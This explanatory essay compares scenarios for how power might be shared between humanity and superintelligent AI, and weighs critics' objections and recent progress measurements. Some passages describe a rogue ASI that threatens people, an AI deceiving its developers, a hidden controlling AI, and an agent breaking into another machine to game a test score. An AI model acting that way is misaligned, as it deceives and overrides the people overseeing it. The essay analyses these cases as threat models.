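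Aristotle classified governments by how many people rule and whether they rule for the common good or for themselves. Inoue applies this scheme to ASI in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*. A singleton is rule by one, which resembles a philosopher-king if the ASI is aligned and a tyranny if it isn't. A multipolar world is rule by a few. Inoue expects this to be a selfish oligarchy, because the owners of ASIs would compete, and considers a public-spirited aristocracy highly improbable.

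Rule by many would be an "ecosystem", in which many kinds of AI, people and companies depend on each other. The idea goes back to a 2017 interview with the Japanese AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa. Such an ecosystem could settle into a stable form of shared government or collapse into mob rule. Inoue finds it the most promising of the three because an ASI that depended on the network would have a reason to keep it stable. But the scenario assumes this dependence, and in Mohseni's model, an ASI loses that reason as it becomes able to manage without people.

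### Placing the scenarios

The table sorts the scenarios by who ends up with the power to decide. An asterisk marks scenarios that could also fit in another column. RAND's scenarios concern AGI, so those under uplift describe humans commanding a system that may be weaker than an ASI.

| | Uplift | Subjugation | Partnership | ASI is not built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, in Conn's summary | Enslaved god | Conquerors, zookeeper, descendants\*, benevolent dictator\*, gatekeeper\*, protector god\* | Libertarian utopia\* | Egalitarian utopia, 1984, reversion, self-destruction |
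| Özcan and colleagues | Rivalry between states | Rapid take-off\* | None | The Plateau, Big AI |
| Pavel and colleagues | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads, Cold War 2, The Wild Frontier, The New '90s, Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | None | The Corked Bottle, Mushroom Cloud Computing |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Hypercompetition, Hyperpower\* | Rogue ASI | None | AI Stall, Precarious Precipice |
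| *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* | Dominance | Extinction | None | Replacement |
| Inoue | Oligarchy\*, aristocracy\* | Tyranny\*, philosopher-king\* | Stable ecosystem, mob rule\* | None |

Some of the placements need explanation. Conn lists superintelligences among the inhabitants of the libertarian utopia but not of the egalitarian one. In "Big AI", AI agents are very capable but still need human oversight. The Centre for Future Generations treats alignment as a separate question, so a rapid take-off could end in uplift or subjugation. Inoue does not distinguish an ASI from the organisation that owns it, so four of Inoue's entries could belong to either column. Mob rule does not fit any column well, because nobody rules and hardly anyone gains.

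The partnership column is nearly empty, but this is weak evidence that partnership is unlikely. Pavel and colleagues asked which country would gain, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota looked for security risks; neither aim leads naturally to partnership scenarios. None of the sets that combine variables includes how much an ASI would still need people, which matters a great deal for partnership. Similarly, half of Tegmark's outcomes fall under subjugation, but that doesn't mean subjugation has a 50 per cent probability.

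### Rulers that people like, and rulers that are people

In Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario, everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. It counts as subjugation here because people could not remove the AI if they changed their minds, though someone judging by happiness might call it a partnership.

The protector god scenario is harder for the people living in it to classify, because most of them would think humans were in charge. The AI makes people happy while preserving their feeling of being in control, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists.

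The gatekeeper does almost nothing except prevent anyone from building another superintelligence. People would still run their own governments and could presumably still fight wars, so daily life might look the same as it would without superintelligence. In Tegmark's "1984" scenario, a human surveillance state enforces a similar ban. People could in principle overthrow that state and repeal its ban, but they could not overthrow the gatekeeper or lift its ban.

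In the libertarian utopia, peace between people and superintelligences depends on property rights, which somebody has to enforce. If the superintelligences ran the courts and the police, people would keep their homes only as long as the superintelligences obeyed the law. People might also sell their property for too little to a much smarter buyer. The scenario is a partnership only if people keep some way to defend what they own.

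A small group commanding an ASI raises the opposite difficulty, because the rulers are human but most people have no share in their power. Cass-Beggs and da Mota assume that whoever controls an ASI is effectively omnipotent compared with everyone else. They think the faction controlling the first ASI would probably end up in charge of both the government and the AI companies, whichever it started from. It could then impose its values on later generations. For everyone outside the faction, this form of uplift would be very close to subjugation.

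They suggest placing the ASI under an organisation that includes rival military powers, so that each could threaten to retaliate if another tried to seize it. They doubt that ordinary constitutional checks would be enough. The threat of retaliation is a sensible way to discourage an attempt, but it is hard to reconcile with their assumption that the ASI would be omnipotent. The other powers would have to notice the seizure and respond before it succeeded, because they would be unable to retaliate afterwards.

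A scenario can also change columns as it unfolds. The rogue ASI at first lacks the resources to act alone, so it hires, persuades or threatens people to help it, and may give them new medicines and energy technologies. To those people, the early years could look like a partnership. Hypercompetition becomes Hyperpower if one of the rivals wins, and *AI 2040* is designed to pass through several kinds of relationship.

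### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes something that could happen so that people can think through the consequences, whereas a forecast gives the probability that it will happen. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider human control of ASI highly unlikely, at least if ASI arrives soon, but they include two scenarios with a controllable ASI because some companies and governments are aiming for one. Pavel and colleagues chose scenarios for their potential impact and state that these "are not meant to be predictions". *AI 2027* aims at predictive accuracy, so it is fair to criticize it if the events it describes don't happen.

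Adding a detail to a scenario can never make it more probable, because it excludes every version of events without that detail. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that an ASI takes power from humanity by 2045. If that happens, there is a 50 per cent chance that an American company built the ASI. If both are true, there is a 40 per cent chance that it takes over through the armed forces, and if all three are true, there is a 30 per cent chance that a crisis over Taiwan gives it the opportunity. The full story has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.012, or 1.2 per cent.

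The longer story can still feel more likely, because each event supplies a reason for the next. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though a break in relations after an invasion would also count as a break in relations for the first group.

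The same arithmetic limits how much refuting one scenario can lower the probability of takeover. Proving the Taiwan version impossible would remove at most 1.2 of the 20 percentage points, because the other 18.8 come from takeovers that happen in some other way. Whether a reader finds a detailed scenario gripping or absurd is therefore a poor guide to the probability of the broad outcome it illustrates.

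### What AI researchers expect

Surveys usually cover broad outcomes instead. One of the largest is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (January 2024), by Katja Grace and five colleagues, who surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Pavel and colleagues say the sample came from people who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals. They cite its estimate of a 50 per cent chance that machines could automate all human tasks by 2047. This estimate is about what machines could do and doesn't address who would then hold power.

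The survey also asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. A different group of respondents was asked for the chance of this outcome resulting from human inability to control future advanced AI systems, and their median was 10 per cent. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. The two groups may have differed by chance, but naming a cause may also have made the outcome easier to imagine, as in the example of the invasion of Poland.

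Both questions concern the worst forms of subjugation. The first could also cover an uplift scenario in which people destroyed themselves with weapons an ASI designed for them. Neither measures the chance of partnership, and respondents could reasonably disagree about whether life under a kind ruler would count as severe disempowerment.

The answers also depend on who is asked. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's argument gave a lower figure, 1 per cent, but they were answering a somewhat different question. AI researchers know more about the technology but have no special record of predicting politics or war. Their answers are three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

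### Why optimists and pessimists disagree

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines why people reach such different conclusions about AI's risks, which probabilities alone don't explain. It uses 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models broke down what guests said about the risks into conclusions and the premises behind them, then labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a definition, a claim about cause and effect, or a value judgement. Two models did each task separately, and a third checked and combined their work.

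On existential risk, this produced 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one, except those from the same speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the 9,182 pairs. They then used the models to look for the root disagreements, those that would remain if the two speakers settled all their other differences.

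| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Current facts | 39% | 19% |
| Values | 17% | 11% |

The two sides disagree mostly about how AI works and what it will do, and much less about the present state of the technology, even though they discuss it at length.

Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they differ over whether safety measures can keep pace with AI and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks that people's own AI assistants will block manipulative AIs, as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to run without a single bug for a century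 or more.

Koçak and colleagues summarise the debate as design versus emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as a product whose makers can anticipate and control what it does. Some argue that it will lack the drives that evolution gave animals. Pessimists tend to see AI as a process that produces abilities and failures nobody foresaw. The most common pessimistic argument, from 12 speakers, is that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. The dispute is largely about where an ASI's goals would come from, which also separates many of the uplift scenarios from the subjugation ones. Another ten speakers see no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, which would put them in the last column of the scenario table.

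The guests of one technology podcast are not a representative sample, and two people who had never debated each other might resolve some of their differences if they did. The method also relies on language models to find premises that speakers left unsaid, including 42.5 per cent of the value judgements in the collection. But the extraction seems fairly reliable, since two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196.

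A separate project that brought opposing experts together for months also found that the experts disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, though few changed their minds. Koçak and colleagues think such disagreements can narrow as evidence accumulates, whereas disputes about values need negotiation.

Values may play such a minor role only because these debates are about extinction, which hardly anyone wants. When the podcast's guests discussed AI companions, values accounted for about a third of the disagreements, although that sample was small. Values might also matter more in arguments about the benevolent dictator or descendants scenarios, because two people could agree on exactly how an ASI would treat humanity and still disagree about whether to accept it.

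## Are the scenarios too speculative to be useful?

All of these scenarios are speculative in the sense that they describe a machine nobody has built, but critics usually have more specific objections. Some expect superintelligence to arrive slowly or never. Others say that nobody can test the scenarios, that they project human rivalry onto machines, or that they mainly serve the companies building AI. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others. For instance, a frightening forecast could be right even if a company profits from it.

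### AI as an ordinary technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) presents the best-known alternative to the idea of superintelligence. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming rivals to people, and objects to treating AI like a separate species. The paper describes today's AI as normal technology, predicts that it will remain so for the foreseeable future, and advises treating it that way. Someone could accept the description without accepting the prediction or the advice. Even a person who thought the prediction 90 per cent likely to be right might want a plan in case it was wrong.

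Inventions take time to change how people live. In his slides on the paper, Narayanan separates inventing a method, such as the large language model, from building products on it, such as an AI code editor, and from the gradual spread of those products. He points out that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it will be useful. A model might read X-rays very well, but a hospital would still need regulatory approval, insurance, new procedures and doctors who trusted it.

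AI agents may also spread slowly because they are unreliable. Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors propose measuring reliability separately from accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). Suppose two agents each process 90 per cent of a company's invoices correctly, but one fails only on foreign currencies and the other fails at random. The company could send the foreign-currency invoices to a person and trust the first agent with the rest, but it would have to check everything the second one did. Errors also add up over long jobs, so an agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time would finish 50 steps without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time.

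These are good reasons to expect AI to spread slowly through hospitals, courts and armies. They apply less well to AI research, which a few companies do with tools they build themselves. A failed experiment there wastes some computing time, and nobody outside the company has to adopt anything. Superintelligence could therefore arrive while most workplaces are still learning to use much weaker systems.

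Slow adoption would still matter after that. If factories and power companies took decades to install robots, an ASI would need human workers for longer, and people would keep more of their leverage. Gradual displacement would take longer too.

Past military forecasts also give the sceptics some support. Zweibelson recounts that during the Vietnam War, the American general William Westmoreland predicted that armies would locate and target enemies almost instantly, hit them with the first shot nearly every time and have less need for large forces. Armies can now do some of this, but Russia and Ukraine still sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers into the war that began in 2022.

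A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is so, it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong. On their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves find it strange that interest in the essay surged after GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in August 2025, disappointed people. They question how good someone's evidence was if one product could change their view of where AI is heading. They also observe that two opposed worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them.

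Part of the dispute is about what "AGI" means. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, complains that definitions range from human-level intelligence, through skill at economically useful thinking, to a new form of superintelligent life. A company could truthfully announce AGI under one definition while being decades away under another, so a forecast is hard to check unless it includes a specific milestone.

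### Can anyone test a story about the future?

A scenario that begins in the present makes claims about the next few years that people can check, even though nobody can run an experiment to see whether a superintelligence would take over the world. *AI 2027* tries to be as concrete and quantitative as possible for this reason. It also states that 2027 was its single most likely year for AGI at publication, and that its median estimates were somewhat later.

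In February 2026 they compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each measure a pace, where 100 per cent means that reality is on the scenario's schedule and 50 per cent means that it is moving half as fast. The overall pace was about 65 per cent. Some of the comparisons were:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
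|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company (OpenAI, in reality) | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The software score started at 72 per cent, so AI made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. But most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. For example, AI agents were impressive in demonstrations but often unreliable in practice, as predicted. Some of these predictions were easy to get right, and the authors admit that one long passage about how companies train AI was already true when they published it.

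The 65 per cent figure depends on several judgements. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives an average pace of 75 per cent, but the authors averaged across categories so that computing power would not dominate. There are two figures for growth in the length of programming task that AI can handle, 104 and 66 per cent of the predicted pace, because the graph they originally published contained an error. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of them explained that the score of 17 per cent for how much AI speeds up AI research came mostly from a change of mind about the starting level.

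Progress at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace would delay its events without changing their order. In *AI 2027*, the take-off from fully automated programming to superintelligence lasts through 2027. At the slower pace, it would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the authors put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The authors marked their own work, which is a weakness. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a joint analysis with AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, covers predictions by a wider group. These forecasters expected a score of 88 per cent on the same software test by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81 per cent. But they expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies went on to earn. Because they overestimated one measure and underestimated the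 other, hype or complacency alone is a less convincing explanation for their errors.

An older forecast, Ajeya Cotra's elaborate model of when powerful AI would arrive, shows how much can depend on one number. According to a review quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* at LessWrong, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make AI training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the true figure was around 200 per cent. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 4 and the second by about 240. Because Cotra had stated her assumption as a number, others could find the mistake and correct it.

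These checks test predictions about AI's abilities and revenue much better than predictions about its goals. Another reader argues that nobody can check a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. *AI 2027* could be right about every product and revenue figure up to the committee's vote on Agent-4, and completely wrong about what Agent-4 would do next. It could also be wrong about the dates, with take-off coming in 2035, and still be right about how an AI might deceive its developers.

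Zweibelson expected critics to dismiss his 2023 article as "science fiction claptrap" that had no bearing on Ukraine or Taiwan. He answers that today's military AI is like a baby or toddler compared with what may follow in a few decades, and that armed forces tend to prepare for the last war. People who fought with the first spears and axes could not have foreseen submarines or stealth bombers. This is a fair reason to think far ahead, but it also counts against detailed scenarios, because those early fighters would have got nearly everything wrong if they had tried to plan for such weapons.

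### Apes, colonisers and human rivalry

Other critics think the scenarios give machines a human desire to dominate. Zweibelson's stories are open to this complaint. He argues that war is a human invention and that a superintelligence might wage something people could not recognise. Yet in his story of 2030, the American and Chinese systems behave much like two frightened governments in the Cold War.

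The economist Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, goes further and questions whether the machine is a separate party. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports a talk in which he said superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. He wants people to think of it as a collective system that regulates itself, like life on Earth in James Lovelock's "Gaia hypothesis". He also thinks separating AI from people makes it dangerous and unproductive.

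If Weyl is right, it makes little sense to ask how humanity should bargain with an ASI, because people would be part of it. The important question would be how they share power within the larger system. But calling the whole system superintelligent doesn't settle whether the machines in it could one day run without the people. In Mohseni's terms, Weyl describes a world in which AI's independence stays low, but it could rise.

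Comparisons with colonisers are even looser than those with apes, because they can support opposite conclusions. Zweibelson mentions the Battle of Isandlwana in 1879, where 25,000 Zulu warriors, armed mostly with spears, overwhelmed 1,800 British and colonial troops with modern rifles. One could cite this as proof that numbers can defeat technology, or argue the opposite because the Zulus lost several thousand men in the attack and Britain won the war within six months. Both armies were human, so we can learn very little from the battle about a much larger gap in intelligence.

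The decline of the gorillas shows that one species can endanger another without hating it, but such comparisons can't establish how likely AI is to do the same. The main arguments that AI might take over don't depend on them. Carlsmith's argument depends on power being useful for many goals, and Mohseni's on whether an AI gains by leaving people their resources. Neither requires an AI that wants conquest for its own sake, though critics such as Thorstad dispute whether an AI would go as far as taking over to reach its goals.

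People can also project friendly human qualities onto machines. Picturing an ASI as a mother or a loyal assistant is no more scientific than picturing it as a conqueror. It is more useful to ask questions that researchers could test on a real system, such as whether it resists shutdown, whether it behaves differently when nobody seems to be watching, and how much of its work it could do without people.

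### Who benefits from the story?

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in English and digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks talk of superintelligence is itself doing harm. In his December 2025 Noema magazine essay, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he notes that the loudest warnings come from people racing to build it. He argues that the warnings make these people look indispensable. If only a few responsible experts can protect humanity, they can claim to need enormous investment, light regulation and freedom from democratic control.

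O'Sullivan finds support in OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire them all. Altman returned and the board members who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan takes this as proof that OpenAI set aside its mission to protect humanity as soon as it threatened profits.

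AI is already harming people. In Amazon warehouses, handheld devices set workers' routes and monitor their bathroom breaks. Moderators, mostly in poorer countries, watch videos of child abuse and sexual violence so that AI can learn to filter them, and many suffer psychological trauma. Police forces use facial recognition to identify protesters. O'Sullivan thinks a focus on extinction makes such problems seem trivial, although ordinary laws could reduce them now.

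He also argues that researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since at least the mid-twentieth century. A date that far away is close enough to attract investors but too distant for anyone to be held responsible if the prediction fails.

His account of who gains from the story is persuasive, but a claim can benefit the person making it and still be true. Tobacco companies had an interest in denying that smoking caused cancer, and researchers could advance their careers by proving that it did, so only the evidence about smoking could settle the question. The opposite story about AI can also serve someone's interests, since an AI company that wanted to avoid safety rules would have good reason to describe its product as an ordinary technology.

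The evidence that discussing superintelligence draws attention away from present harms is weaker. O'Sullivan cites Joe Biden's executive order on AI, whose firmest obligations applied to very large models, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared. He also cites a British taskforce that concentrated on extreme risks. He accepts that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms, and he doesn't measure how much more attention those harms would get if people stopped discussing superintelligence.

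Some of his remedies would also help if a superintelligence did arrive. He suggests making developers show that a system is safe before they release it, putting some computing power under public ownership and limiting the most dangerous research by international agreement, all of which someone who feared a takeover could support. He also concedes that abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions of control and long-term risk, and credits Bostrom with organising incoherent fears into a rigorous framework.

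The scenarios also include the small, unaccountable elite that O'Sullivan worries about. In the "slowdown" branch of *AI 2027*, a committee ends up running the world, and in *Gradual Disempowerment*, governments no longer need their citizens. Stories like these give citizens reasons to distrust AI companies, so the scenarios serve those companies' interests less well than he suggests.

### What people have measured

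The research group METR measures an AI's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. This length, called the time horizon, depends on the success rate required, usually 50 or 80 per cent. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the time horizon was doubling about every four months. At that rate, a time horizon of one day would grow to eight days in a year.

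By August the same three forecasters were dissatisfied with the measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), they write that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace human programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether the trend will speed up. So they began to use two other signs of progress, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers.

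Ramez Naam, the critic of Plan A, thinks the time-horizon charts greatly overstate what AI can do. His article *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares them with new data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Test tasks must be tidy enough for a computer to mark, so they leave out much of the vagueness and unexpected trouble of real research. Naam finds that AI can complete only much shorter tasks in real research, and that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would suggest. He considers the forecasters honest and competent, and blames the lack of real-world data when they made their models for their errors.

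Evidence from inside another company seems to point the other way. After four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR reported on 5 November 2026 that the company was making progress roughly twice as fast as in previous years, judging by well-specified tests, and that most of the acceleration came from AI. However, Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying that it would help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much. METR would not be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the old pace.

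Both findings could be correct. Suppose AI did half of all research work instantly, while people did the other half at their usual speed. Research would go twice as fast, even if AI couldn't complete a long project alone. But it couldn't go any faster until AI took over some of the remaining half. So doubling the pace is a very important change, but it doesn't by itself show that progress is about to explode.

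Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drew a stronger conclusion five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the prediction in *AI 2027*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They use the term for AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ a team of the world's best researchers without AI.

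Kokotajlo's published forecasts have moved a good deal in nineteen months:

| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for AGI, though the median is later |
| February 2026 | AI can fully automate programming by 2029 (median) |
| April 2026 | The same milestone by mid-2028 (median) |
| August 2026 | Even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
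| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The milestones differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But the forecast first moved away from 2027 and then back towards it, which doesn't fit O'Sullivan's description of a date that always recedes. The newest figure covers less than the February grading. It measures only the speed-up of research, which was well behind schedule in February, and it depends on one estimate from one company. At the bottom of METR's range, the acceleration from all causes would be only 30 per cent.

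Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about GPT-5 applies here because a single report changed many people's expectations. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thinks expectations moved in the right direction but should have moved months earlier, since the companies had already described their internal pace. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government, but Mother Jones reports that most people in AI safety still expect such dangers to be a few years away.

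All of these dates are much earlier than the ones Zweibelson gave in 2023. He wrote that general AI was "decades away, if ever possible", and that humans would dominate battlefield decisions for another decade or two. He thought a hostile AI singleton might be half a century or several centuries away. The surveys behind his dates are older than today's language models. Superintelligence arrives much sooner in his 2026 short story, but the story is not a forecast.

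Neither the early nor the late dates for superintelligence are certain enough to plan around. thezvi argues that a good plan must hold up whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or much later. Scenarios can help test a plan against both possibilities, even if none of them comes true. For example, a government could ask whether its rules for shutting down a dangerous AI would work if it had to decide within a week, and whether officials would still remember how to use them after ten years without an incident.

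### What can today's systems reveal about command?

Better measurements of ability would not settle whether people could control a superintelligence. The behaviour of existing systems offers some evidence, but reports of strange behaviour need careful reading. Zweibelson retells a story in which two Facebook chatbots developed their own language and programmers shut them down because they could not follow it. He adds that people may have exaggerated the incident.

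*AI 2027* predicted that chatbots would have no unprompted outbursts in 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when one told a user to die. Then Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". Users had encouraged some of this behaviour, but some was unprompted, so AI Futures Project could not decide whether the prediction had failed.

It matters more when an AI agent with access to other computers exceeds its authority. Suppose a company tells an agent to improve its score on a test, and the agent breaks into another machine to find out how the test is marked. This would be strong evidence that the company's instructions and barriers had failed. It would also count against any uplift scenario in which people stay in control of much more capable systems without special effort.

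An agent breaking the rules to get a score would be much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would seize power. The agent might have broken them only to finish its task, and stopped once it had the score. To take over, an AI would also have to pursue goals that outlasted the task, resist attempts to stop it, and defeat everyone who tried. Investigators would need to know what the agent had been told, what it tried to do after getting the score, and whether it hid its actions.

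Outsiders can rarely find this out without a company's help. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff much the same access to its premises and researchers as its own employees have. State laws, agreements with the White House and proposals in Congress are slowly creating requirements for independent audits, but for now each company decides whom to let in, whereas a bank cannot turn its examiners away. Critics of METR doubt that it can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.
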